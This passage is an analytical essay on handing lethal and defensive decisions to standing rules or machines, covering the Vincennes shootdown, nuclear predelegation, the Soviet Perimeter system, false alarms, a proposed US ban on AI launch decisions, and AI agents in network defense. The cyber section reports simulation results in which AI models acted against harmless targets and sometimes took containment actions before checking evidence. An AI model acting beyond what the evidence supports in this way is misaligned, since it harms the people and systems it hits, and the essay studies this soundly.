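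On the morning of July 3, 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's data tapes let investigators compare the plane's actual flight with what the crew believed about it.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did or believed |
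|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | A new contact 47 nautical miles away | They treated it as unidentified and assumed hostile |
| 10:20 | A civilian identification code | They believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 28 nautical miles away and closing | The captain planned to fire at 20, and his superior agreed if he gave a warning first |
| 10:22 | 20 nautical miles away, climbing through 10,000 feet | The captain held fire, and the warnings continued |
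| 10:23 | About 15 nautical miles away, still climbing | A sailor soon began reporting that it was descending |
| 10:24:05 | About 9 nautical miles away, above 12,000 feet and climbing | The captain turned the firing key |

Two missiles destroyed the plane 38 seconds later, killing all 290 people aboard. It had stayed inside its air corridor for the whole flight.

The F-14 report came from a military identification code that appeared briefly on one operator's equipment. The operator had aimed the equipment at the airport and did not adjust its range setting as the airliner approached. Unusual atmospheric conditions carried signals a long way, so the code may have come from a military plane on the ground. Investigators could not fully explain the reports of descent. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude as it changed, but smaller displays could. The officer advising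 him on air defense had one directly in front of him but did not check it. Fogarty's team consulted medical experts on stress, and the general in charge of US forces in the region thought that the crew might have rejected information that did not fit the attack they expected. Three others also believed that the plane was descending, but they may not have reached that view independently. If they did not, their agreement added little to a single report.

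Aegis had performed as designed. Its makers had never claimed that it could identify a type of aircraft, and a person decided to fire. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 trusted a computer that was wrong, whereas the Vincennes crew misread or ignored correct data. Their mistake also reached the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* notes that Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first said the plane had been diving outside its usual corridor.

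### Did correcting the first error cause the second?

The second disaster may have been an overcorrection for the first. The Navy had punished a captain who waited and told the others that they did not have to wait. That made a missed attack look worse, which lowers how certain a captain must be of a threat before firing. A local directive also labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". The regional commander ordered the directive corrected after the shootdown.

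But the rules changed less than this story suggests. The sentence about not absorbing a first attack was in the regional orders before the Stark was hit, and the same orders were still in use in 1988. An amendment from September 1986 also warned that a terrorist attack would most likely come from a craft that seemed to be operating normally. A captain who took this seriously would not be very reassured by an airliner climbing along a civilian route. A few days after the attack, an admiral in the Gulf said that the rules of engagement remained unchanged, according to The Press' *U.S. Navy begins inquiry into Stark incident* (1987), although revisions followed. The main change may therefore have been in superiors' expectations, which the U.S. Naval Institute also uses to explain the Stark's passivity.

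The captain had other reasons to fear an attack. US and Iranian forces had fought in the same waters in April, Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around July 4. Other crews faced similar pressures. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the region challenged aircraft 150 times. Only two of those aircraft were airliners, and the ships shot down neither. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the frigate USS Sides also tracked the flight and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired. The Sides crew had an easier decision because their ship was about 18 nautical miles away and was not fighting the gunboats.

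Two senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about the decisive cause. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings still had to count as a threat. Crowe was defending the crew, and he also recommended withdrawing the one administrative censure. The defense secretary did so, according to the papers with Fogarty's report. But Crowe's defense of the crew counts against their guidance, because if he was right, that guidance could lead a ship in the same situation to shoot down an airliner even without the mistakes about its type and altitude.

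The new emphasis on early self-defense probably made the shootdown more likely, but we can't tell by how much from two incidents. It also poorly addressed what had gone wrong on the Stark, whose crew most needed to take simple precautions sooner. Even simple precautions carry risks. On June 8, 1988, an airliner obeyed a warning from the frigate USS Halyburton to turn and nearly collided with another civilian plane.

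### Hostile intent in Iraq and Afghanistan

Soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan faced the same problem at checkpoints. A driver who did not stop might be a suicide bomber or have missed the signals. Before shooting to kill, troops usually had to take steps such as using hand signals, lights and warning shots. But a confused driver who kept going looked more hostile after each step, much as Flight 655 did after each unanswered radio call. Because an imminent threat need not be immediate, soldiers could also infer hostile intent from behavior well short of an attack, such as digging beside a road at night.

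US military reports from Iraq, leaked in 2010, recorded nearly 700 civilian deaths in such encounters between 2004 and 2009. In 2010, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the international forces in Afghanistan, said of checkpoint and convoy shootings there, "We have shot an amazing number of people". To his knowledge, none of them had proved to be a threat. That suggests a very high rate of false alarms. However, soldiers may have recorded the shooting of a real bomber as an enemy attack, and a well-guarded checkpoint may deter bombers who never appear in any record.

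Commanders could limit the use of force without rewriting the standing definition of hostile intent. In July 2009, McChrystal restricted air strikes on homes but left the right of self-defense in place. The United Nations mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to Afghan government and international forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010, even though total civilian deaths rose. These figures are consistent with the restrictions having saved lives, but they cover many kinds of operation besides decisions about hostile intent, and tactics also changed in other ways.

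### Drones near military bases

The default is often stricter at bases inside the United States. Commanders abroad may generally use any lawful weapon that nobody has restricted. Commanders doing security work at home follow separate standing rules and need the defense secretary's approval for weapons and tactics that those rules do not already allow. Small drones are hard to fit into either system because a hobbyist's drone may look the same as a spy's or an attacker's.

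A law passed in 2016 lets the military disable or destroy drones that threaten designated sites. Pentagon guidance announced in January 2026 gave commanders more room to act beyond a base's fence and made clear that unauthorized surveillance of a designated site counts as a threat. This standard is broader than hostile intent, which requires a threat of force.

The latest change puts pressure on officials who delay or deny requests to use counter-drone equipment. In a memo dated November 5, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The memo mainly concerns approvals for buying and fielding the equipment, so it does not by itself let more people shoot. But it makes refusal more visible than approval,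 as the Stark reprimands made waiting look riskier than firing. A record of drones destroyed by mistake and aircraft put in danger would give officials a reason to weigh the risks of acting too.

### Giving the same judgment to a machine

In a fully automatic mode, the Vincennes would have spared Flight 655 only if someone had already chosen the right criteria. If instructed to engage any aircraft from Iran that ignored warnings and came within 10 nautical miles, the ship would have shot down Flight 655 without anyone misreading a display. Also requiring the aircraft to be descending would have prevented this, because Aegis had the correct altitude. But that requirement would also have kept the ship from engaging an attacker in level flight, and Crowe pointed out that a plane at Flight 655's altitude could still have attacked the ship.

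An order to act on "hostile intent" leaves that choice to the machine. The phrase does not specify how much weight to give an unanswered radio call or a civilian code. People settle such questions using their training, their briefings and their sense of how the Navy treated the last captain who faced a similar decision. The Vincennes had missed two exercises tailored to the Gulf because it deployed early, though Fogarty found its training satisfactory overall. A machine would not become more cautious or more aggressive because the Navy had reprimanded someone. Engineers would have to change its settings or retrain it. That could leave a clearer record of the decision, but it could also copy one mistake to every ship.

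Human judgment is not a reliable benchmark either. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader describes a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm the enemy's position, so Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. US fighter pilots made a similar mistake in 1994, when they shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. A fair test of a defensive AI would compare it with real crews, including those of the Stark and the Vincennes and the more successful crews of the Coontz and the Sides.

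Ramos still opposes letting machines make lethal decisions in close ground combat, because soldiers there must infer intent from context in chaotic surroundings. He would accept AI that combines sensor data and points out contradictions. The Vincennes needed only a simple version of this, such as the display Crowe recommended exploring, which would show whether a contact was ascending or descending. It would have contradicted the false report and left the decision to the captain.

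## Nuclear predelegation and automatic retaliation

US forces need an order from the president to use nuclear weapons, unless a president has approved an exception in advance. An enemy might therefore hope to escape retaliation by killing the president, or by cutting the communications that carry the order, in the first minutes of a war. After a strike on Washington, commanders might have nobody to ask, even if they had time. Forces may also have too little time to ask someone who is available, as when a ship is under missile attack. From the mid-1950s, presidents dealt with both problems by authorizing senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in defined emergencies, a practice called predelegation.

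### Eisenhower's instructions

The first exception was for air defense. In 1955 a panel of scientists advised President Dwight Eisenhower to give the military "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads" against attacking bombers. Antiaircraft weapons of the time often missed fast, high-flying planes, but a nuclear warhead could destroy them without a direct hit. Eisenhower approved the advance authority on April 18, 1956, according to *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) from the National Security Archive, a research institute that gets government secrets declassified. By 1961, air-defense weapons made up as much as a fifth of the US nuclear arsenal.

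Eisenhower approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and detailed instructions in late 1959. The recipients included the heads of Strategic Air Command (which controlled the long-range bombers and land-based missiles), European Command and Atlantic Command. Their powers depended on the emergency.

| Emergency | What the commander could do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers approaching the United States, or submarines about to fire missiles at it | Use nuclear weapons against the attackers in the air or at sea | No time to ask |
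| A major attack on US forces abroad | Use them against the attacking forces, but not automatically against Soviet territory | The president is out of reach, or waiting would mean a catastrophic defeat |
| A nuclear attack on the United States | Retaliate against the country responsible | Confirmation of the attack, and no contact with the president |

In the last two cases, according to the National Security Archive, a commander first had to "make every effort" to consult the president, as far as the survival of the command allowed. Eisenhower considered the first case "a very much less serious matter" because the targets were military and some distance from civilians.

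The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces, with large deletions, the order to the head of Strategic Air Command. The order limited nuclear use to "circumstances of grave necessity" and made each commander responsible for ensuring that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". The permission lapsed once the commander could reach the president or a successor. A parallel order, the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, instructed the commander to warn bomber crews that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. A bomber attack could therefore be reversed in its first hours, unlike a missile launch.

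*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes how closely Eisenhower supervised the wording of the instructions. He objected that giving the authority to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want commanders to pass it down without his specific approval. In November 1959 he asked Thomas Gates, the deputy defense secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they agreed on the letter and spirit of the instructions. Only six or seven of them were to read the document, and each had to certify that nobody else had seen it.

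Even so, the instructions left much to commanders' judgment. They could not use nuclear weapons over a minor border incident, but they had to decide when an assault counted as "major". For US forces overseas, the definition of an attack mostly did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional weapons. The commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war if Soviet-led forces had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks alone. Burr reports that Eisenhower had reservations about this, but it fitted his view of deterrence, and he thought the Soviet leaders would not choose to destroy themselves.

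### Kennedy and Johnson

John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Within days his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a subordinate who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place through the Berlin and Cuban crises.

During the Cuban missile crisis, the Joint Chiefs of Staff could quickly restrict the air-defense authorization to conventional warheads, but doing so would have left crews at most sites with almost nothing to fire. In October 1962, US commanders feared an attack by Soviet bombers based in Cuba. The rules for the Florida area allowed only conventional warheads. General John Gerhart, who ran North American air defense, asked whether this overrode his standing authority to use nuclear ones, and pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules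 antiaircraft missiles had no other kind. The Joint Chiefs confirmed the restriction, unless events elsewhere showed that a wider attack was under way. The battalion on its way to Florida had conventional warheads for all 72 of its missiles, but a staff check found that 34 other sites had only two conventional warheads each.

The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) suggests that the Cuban missile crisis turned Defense Secretary Robert McNamara against predelegation. In January 1963 he called it "not in the US interest". He feared that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that Lyndon Johnson approve updated predelegation instructions, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's.

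The most dangerous part of the predelegation orders came up for review only in October 1968, according to *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). If the president died or disappeared during an attack, the standing orders, code-named Furtherance, then called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked or the attack was conventional or accidental. Johnson's advisers unanimously recommended allowing a limited response against the country that had attacked, and a conventional response to a conventional attack. The national security adviser, Walt Rostow, said of the old orders, "This was dangerous." Johnson approved the change the next day.

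These orders are hard to reconcile with the 1959 text, which allowed retaliation only against "the enemy identified as responsible". The likely explanation is the war plan the commanders would have carried out. Burr notes that the first unified US war plan, from 1960, did not distinguish between the Soviet Union and China. Later versions let a president spare individual countries, but the 1964 predelegation instructions apparently did not require a commander to do so. A carefully worded authorization can therefore set off a much larger response than intended if the only prepared response is large.

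### A secret for four decades

The looser air-defense rule leaked almost at once. In September 1957 General Earle Partridge told *U.S. News and World Report* that the president had approved using any available weapon against a hostile aircraft "without reference to anybody". Few people noticed until *The New York Times* repeated his statement a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its ban on discussing the subject.

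The wider instructions stayed secret much longer. During the 1964 election campaign, after the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater raised the subject, Johnson denied that commanders had any such authority. Bundy advised Johnson to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson did not correct the record. According to Burr, the first published reference may date from 1983. The first documents became public in 1998, followed by a partly censored text of Eisenhower's instructions in 2001 and the notes of the 1968 meeting in 2012. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, indicates that predelegation lasted at least until the late 1980s. Its present status is secret.

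Keeping the instructions secret reduced their deterrent value, since an enemy could not fear instructions it did not know about. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, expected them to leak to allied governments and worried that those governments might then restrict nuclear weapons on their territory or expel US forces. The record on the second test, human authority, is mixed. The president had the right to decide, and he did so carefully. But voters and most of Congress did not know about the permission, so they could not object to it.

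### Always and never

Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give a valid order and never to work otherwise. Most measures that help with one goal make the other harder to achieve. The political scientist Peter Feaver calls this conflict the "always/never dilemma" in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a book on civilian control of US nuclear weapons.

Invented numbers can illustrate the conflict. Suppose that a surprise attack has a 50 percent chance of killing or cutting off each person who can order retaliation, and that each of them has a one in 1,000 chance per year of giving the order by mistake or without justification.

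| Who can give the order | Chance that an order is still possible after the attack | Chance of a wrongful order in a year |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 50% | 0.1% |
| Any one of seven people | 99% | 0.7% |
| Any two of seven people together | 94% | 0.002% |

The large apparent advantage of requiring two people depends on the survivors being able to talk to each other, and the attack may have destroyed their means of doing so. The last figure is also correct only if their mistakes are independent, but one false report could deceive both.

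Electronic locks help ensure that nuclear weapons are never used without authorization. A permissive action link keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered these locks for US nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied troops or a rogue officer might otherwise have been able to use one. But if only the president has the code, killing the president disables the weapon. For predelegation to work, commanders must hold the codes too. The lock then no longer protects against misuse by those commanders, but it still stops everyone else, which enforces Eisenhower's rule against passing the authority further down.

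When the armed forces applied such locks, they sometimes put the ability to launch when ordered ahead of preventing unauthorized launches. Blair said that Strategic Air Command kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977, although the Air Force has denied this. US missile submarines had no comparable lock until the late 1990s, because a crew might lose contact with its commanders just when it needed a code. The Navy instead required several crew members to cooperate in a launch.

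### Britain's letters

Britain handles the same problem by having each new prime minister write identical letters by hand to the commanders of its four missile submarines. Each letter is kept sealed in a safe on board. A commander may open it only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a designated deputy can give orders. The historian Peter Hennessy reports that the checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. The prime minister's options reportedly include telling the commander to retaliate, not to retaliate, to join an allied navy or to decide for himself or herself. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

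The letter is an unusually clear standing authorization. It has one author and expires with that author's term, so no successor inherits it by inaction, as Kennedy inherited Eisenhower's predelegation. Its trigger is a standard that a trained officer applies over hours or days. The officer can take that long because a submarine at sea is hard to find, so the letter needs no fast sensor or machine. An enemy also cannot know whether the submarine will retaliate, since the prime minister may have ordered it not to fire.

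The weakness is on the "never" side. British submarines do not need a code from shore to launch, so protection against misuse depends on the crew's discipline and procedures. The prime minister also writes the letter before any attack, without knowing who might attack or why.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built something closer to a machine. Perimeter, which people often call the Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. The best-known account is David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), which draws on interviews with Valery Yarynich, an officer who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications. In that account, the system went through four steps:

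1. In a crisis, the leadership switched it on and so gave permission in advance.
2. Sensors for light, shock waves and radiation checked whether nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory.
3. The system checked whether communication with the military leadership had failed.
4. If both conditions held, authority passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch command rockets. These would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles below.

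Soviet designers had considered a version with no people in step 4, but Hoffman reports that the leadership rejected it, so by this account Perimeter was largely but not completely automatic. It is less clear how much the officers could decide. They would have been cut off, with instruments indicating a nuclear attack on their country and orders that covered exactly that case. They might have refused, as people sometimes do, or they might have carried out the orders without using their own judgment. The evidence comes from a small number of insiders, and the present design is secret. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system still existed and was on duty.

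Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safety measure. Without it, a leader who receives an uncertain warning has to choose between launching at once and risking the loss of the whole arsenal. With Perimeter switched on, the leader can wait, because retaliation will follow even if the warning proves true and the capital is destroyed. Perimeter also requires actual explosions, which are much harder to mistake than a radar signal. But an accidental or terrorist explosion during a communications failure could resemble a decapitating attack. This is why it matters that Perimeter is switched on only in a crisis, although both the explosion and the communications failure are more likely then.

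### Cuba and the submarine B-59

In 1962, Soviet local control of nuclear weapons depended much more on individuals. The Soviet force in Cuba had roughly a hundred warheads for short-range weapons, and US planners did not know they were there. Three decades later, General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had orally authorized the commander, General Issa Pliyev, to use short-range rockets against a US invasion if Pliyev could not reach Moscow. Staff officers drafted a written version of the authorization, but the defense minister did not sign it.

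On October 22, as Kennedy prepared to announce the blockade, Moscow ordered Pliyev to get ready to fight without nuclear weapons. Five days later it told him explicitly that he needed its approval to use them. So the leadership withdrew its permission just when an invasion became likely. But the warheads had no electronic locks, and bombing might have cut Pliyev off from Moscow. Officers under attack could then have used the weapons despite the order.

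On October 27, US destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 near the blockade line and dropped small practice charges to signal it to surface. The United States had told Moscow about these signals, but the message apparently never reached the crew. The submarine was hot, its batteries were low, it had lost contact with Moscow, and it carried one nuclear torpedo. According to Vadim Orlov, a communications specialist on board, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a staff officer of equal rank who happened to be aboard, helped calm him, and the submarine surfaced.

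Another version, from Arkhipov himself, places the danger after the submarine surfaced, when US planes flew low over it, firing and dropping flares. Savitsky took this for an attack and wanted to dive and arm the torpedo, until Arkhipov, whose presence was not part of the safety design, recognized that the Americans were signaling. Other Soviet veterans have doubted that Savitsky came close to firing. The formal rule required an order from Moscow, though some captains remembered looser oral guidance before they sailed. In both versions, the crew had the weapon, unclear authority to use it, and signals they could easily misread.

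### Three false alarms

Nuclear warning systems have also produced false alarms because of their own faults. A missile launched from the other side's territory takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast may take ten or less. Detecting and checking an attack and transmitting an order would have left a US president or Soviet leader perhaps ten minutes to decide, and sometimes almost none.

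| Date | What people saw | Cause | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 9, 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack on US warning screens | Data from a training exercise on a live computer | Checked the satellites and radars directly, and found nothing within about six minutes |
| June 3, 1980 | Changing numbers of incoming missiles on screens at US command posts | A faulty computer chip, which put false numbers into messages | Compared the screens with the sensors and with each other within minutes |
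| September 26, 1983 | First one and then four more US missile launches on a Soviet satellite system | Sunlight reflected from high clouds | The duty officer reported a false alarm within a few minutes |

Both American alarms led to action before anyone had ruled out an attack. In 1979 fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. In 1980 bomber crews started their engines. These were small, reversible steps, like those the crew of the Stark failed to take. The chip that caused the 1980 alarm caused another three days later, while engineers were looking for the fault. Afterwards the Air Force moved software testing away from the live system and added better checks for errors in messages.

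The Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had harder evidence to dismiss, because his satellites really had detected bright light over a US missile field. Ground radars could not confirm a launch until the missiles rose above the horizon many minutes later. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. His job was to report to superiors who would advise the leadership, not to launch missiles, so a wrong report would not necessarily have started a war.

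### What the near misses prove

People often cite Petrov and Arkhipov as proof that a person must stay in the decision, but the cases support a narrower claim. A machine programmed to launch whenever the warning screens showed an attack would have launched in 1979 and 1980, and one that relied on the Soviet satellites would have launched in 1983. No responsible designer would let a single source trigger a nuclear launch, though. Comparing the screens with the sensors settled both American alarms, and a program could have done that. Petrov's reasoning about the size of the attack would have been harder to program, unless someone had thought of that case.

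Getting three alarms right is weak evidence that the people were reliable, since someone tossing a coin would do so one time in eight. There were also many less famous alarms. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater reported in 1980 that US warning centers had evaluated 147 false alarms in 18 months, four of which had raised the alert level. Most were easy to dismiss, however, so they provide little evidence of what people do when a warning is convincing and time is short.

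The sample is also one-sided. If someone had launched in response to a false alarm, there might be no historians left to study it. Everyone who studies the near misses lives in a world where they ended well, and that would be true whether people had been very reliable or merely lucky. Secrecy may hide other cases, including some in which a machine or a routine check stopped an error before anyone had to intervene.

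The record provides evidence only about the "never" side of Feaver's dilemma, because no country has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. Holding back was right in all of these cases, so a machine incapable of launching would have produced the right outcome every time. Nobody knows whether the same caution would have led Petrov or his American counterparts to dismiss a real attack.

### Barring AI from the decision to launch

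In Lima on November 16, 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first such statement by the United States and China together. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022. The Lima statement does not define human control or include a way to verify it. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, would arguably comply, since leaders switch it on and officers launch the rockets.

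The US Senate Armed Services Committee's 2027 defense bill would go further by banning the use of autonomy or AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". The Arms Control Association traces the idea to a bipartisan proposal of 2023. The bill would not stop AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons, which a separate proposal by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would ban. The quoted words also do not cover a system that evaluates warnings and tells a president that an attack is under way. If the president had only six minutes to decide and one confident assessment to rely on, that assessment might largely determine the decision.

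The words also leave open whether a standing authorization counts as a president's decision to launch. If a president switched on a system that later launched by itself, supporters could argue that the president had already made the decision and the machine only carried it out. Opponents could answer that the machine decided whether the trigger had occurred, and therefore whether to launch. Lawmakers could settle this by requiring a person to order each launch after the attack has begun.

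The provision is not yet law. Senate Democrats stopped the bill from advancing in July because of the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026). The House passed its version that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In mid-October, Cooper and Burke were still comparing the House's text with the Senate committee's draft (*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). On December 3, the Senate majority leader took a procedural step towards combining the defense bill with a measure to fund the government past December 11 (Rosenberg and Rainey, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*, 2026). Negotiators could still change or drop the nuclear provision.

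### The case for a dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear strategy, proposed an automated US response in *War on the Rocks* in 2019 and defended it again in 2024. They argue that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons shorten the warning of an attack, while a president still needs time to understand it and decide. If an enemy believed it could strike before the president acted, deterrence might fail. They suggest a system, possibly using AI, that would detect an attack and direct a response the president had chosen beforehand.

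Warning time is shrinking, but this creates an emergency mainly for weapons that an attack could destroy, such as missiles in silos. The United States also keeps missile submarines at sea that can retaliate days after an attack. Their crews need a valid order and a way to receive it. More robust communications, successors in different places, or predelegation can meet these needs without an automatic launch.

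Lowther and McGiffin could reply that successors may hesitate, and that a machine makes retaliation certain. Survey experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz offer some evidence that automation makes a threat more credible. But almost all the benefit of such a system comes from deterring an attack. Retaliation cannot save the cities that the first strike has already hit, and a mistaken response would start the war that the system is meant to prevent. Under the formula for weighing errors, the system should therefore retaliate only if it is nearly certain that the attack is real. Engineers would also have to design and test it without data from any real nuclear attack, against opponents with strong reasons to deceive it. Whether retaliation would be justified once deterrence has failed is a separate moral question.

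A more modest proposal would give AI a supporting role. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in 2024 that AI could help leaders process information faster but must not make the decision for them. AI could have shortened the confusion over the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by comparing sensors and exposing contradictions. However, if it were used to produce a single verdict, it could hide the disagreement between sources that revealed those errors.

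Yarynich argued that a dead hand gives leaders a reason to wait, which may be the best argument for having one. The argument is weakest for a country with submarines that an enemy cannot find, and strongest for one with a small arsenal and a leader whom a single strike might kill. A 2022 North Korean law requires the country's forces to strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command system. That may mean predelegation to officers rather than a machine. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership in a war, so a conventional raid, or a false report of one, could trigger this response before any nuclear weapon had exploded.

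## Automated defense of computer networks

Companies have let security software act against suspected intruders for decades because its mistakes are usually easy to reverse. An analyst can lift a wrong block in seconds once someone notices it. AI systems now do some of this work under standing authorizations, which are easiest to justify on the defender's own network and harder to justify the further a response reaches beyond it.

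### From blocking traffic to striking back

The table lists the usual responses, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Response | What it does | Harm if it is a mistake | Who can permit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | Refuses connections to or from an address | Cuts off a customer or supplier | The network's owner |
| Isolating a machine | Cuts a computer off from everything except the security team | Stops every service that runs on it | The network's owner |
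| Disabling an account | Ends a user's sessions and refuses new logins | Locks an employee out of everything | The network's owner |
| Redirecting control traffic | Sends infected computers' calls for instructions to a server the defender controls | Takes a legitimate service offline | The network's owner, or whoever controls the address on the wider internet |
| Changing software on other people's machines | Deletes malware or installs a repair | Breaks a computer whose owner never agreed | The machine's owner or a court |
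| Striking back | Damages the attacker's systems | Hits an innocent party's hijacked computer, or starts a conflict | A government |

The order is only approximate. Isolating one laptop is a smaller step than disabling the account that runs a company's backups.

Defenders can be able to act against malware before they have the right to do so. In 2023 the French security firm Sekoia took over an internet address that computers infected with one version of the PlugX malware still contacted for instructions. The firm could have sent them a command to delete the malware, but it left that decision to national authorities because the computers belonged to other people.

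### What belongs in the action envelope

Ghanem's "pre-authorised action envelope" is the most developed scheme for deciding what a machine may do alone. The accountable person chooses which actions to include, mainly ones that the organization can undo in time, and people later audit a sample of them. Other actions need approval first.

Under a standing authorization, a defensive system may block a suspicious address if the block expires automatically. It may isolate a computer that the business depends on only if the organization has tested an automatic way to restore it. It may install a software patch, but only on a small trial group and with automatic rollback. A human must always decide whether to retrain the detector or switch off a security control.

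Ghanem's detailed rule is looser than this summary suggests. It allows an urgent action that is either reversible or can be independently verified as correct, so an irreversible deletion could qualify. A reversible action can also cause lasting harm. A hospital can reconnect an isolated server in a minute, but it can't undo harm to a patient whose records were unavailable in the meantime. Ghanem does require the envelope to limit the consequences of isolation, and for a hospital that limit matters more than how quickly it can reconnect the server.

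Suppose that at 2 a.m. a company's file server starts sending customer records to an unfamiliar address at 100 megabits a second. The head of security has approved the following arrangement.

| Permission | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The system acts alone | Block traffic from the server to that address for an hour, save the logs and page the analyst on duty | Easy to undo |
| The system asks first | Isolate the server, or disable the administrator account that started the transfer | The server also processes orders, and the account runs other systems |
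| The system may not act | Delete files, or interfere with the computer receiving the data | The company can't undo a deletion and doesn't own the other computer |

If the leak is real, every minute of delay lets out another 750 megabytes that nobody can recall. But the IT department may have switched to a new backup provider that afternoon without telling the security team, in which case the block makes the night's backup fail. When the block expires at 3 a.m., the backup restarts and the system blocks it again. The head of security has allowed for this by limiting the system to two blocks before a person must review the case. The analyst wakes up, recognizes the provider and adds it to the list of permitted addresses. The backup is late, but automatic isolation would also have stopped the company's orders.

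The audit should also cover why the rule failed. The rule relied on the assumption that backups went only to known addresses, and nobody had connected that assumption to the IT department's plans. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, recommends tracking the assumptions behind a delegated power so that people can tell when one stops being true. Dykstra also points out that approval by an AI agent makes nobody responsible unless the organization has assigned someone that responsibility.

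### Speed and errors in tests

Public measurements come mostly from simulations. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company with 200 employees and infrastructure modelled on Google's published designs. AI models typically took about one to six seconds to review an alert, and in six seconds the leaking server would lose only 75 megabytes. The models removed 90 percent of the false alarms they saw but dismissed 31 to 44 percent of the real attacks.

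The choice of trigger greatly affects both how many attacks are detected and how many false alarms are raised. In Canale's simulation, matching single events against known attack patterns found 73 percent of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. A method that combined weak signals about the same person or device found 49 percent, with no more than ten false alarms a day. The best complete system, which used Google's Gemini 4 to review the less certain alerts, found 61 percent with 5.8 false alarms a day, but only 17 percent of attacks of the types Canale had held back during tuning. As Canale acknowledges, these are best-case results because the simulated company logs everything.

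AI models that choose the response themselves have made more mistakes. In *OpenSec*, Barnes (2026) had four models investigate a simulated intrusion that began with a deceptive email. The models could isolate computers, block domains and reset user accounts. Each played 40 scenarios of up to 15 steps. GPT-5.2 typically acted at the fourth step and took at least one wrong action in 82.5 percent of scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and took at least one wrong action in 45 percent, but it took no containment action in more than a third of scenarios.

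All four models identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against harmless targets, taking more than four wrong actions for every ten right ones. Three of them usually acted before looking up trusted evidence about the target. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the result suggests that requiring this lookup before any action would be a useful bound. Ordinary software could enforce the requirement without relying on the model to follow it.

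Carrying out a response takes little time, but deciding on one can take far longer. *Endpoint Security Agent* (2025) reports that its software disabled accounts in an average of 0.8 seconds, with a 99.1 percent success rate. That rate appears to measure whether the command worked, not whether an attacker controlled the account. The AI agent in *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) took an average of 20 minutes to plan five actions, by which time the leaking server would have lost 15 gigabytes. An AI that plans its response during an attack may therefore act too late, and choosing the response beforehand avoids that delay.

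### Welchia: a repair that nobody authorized

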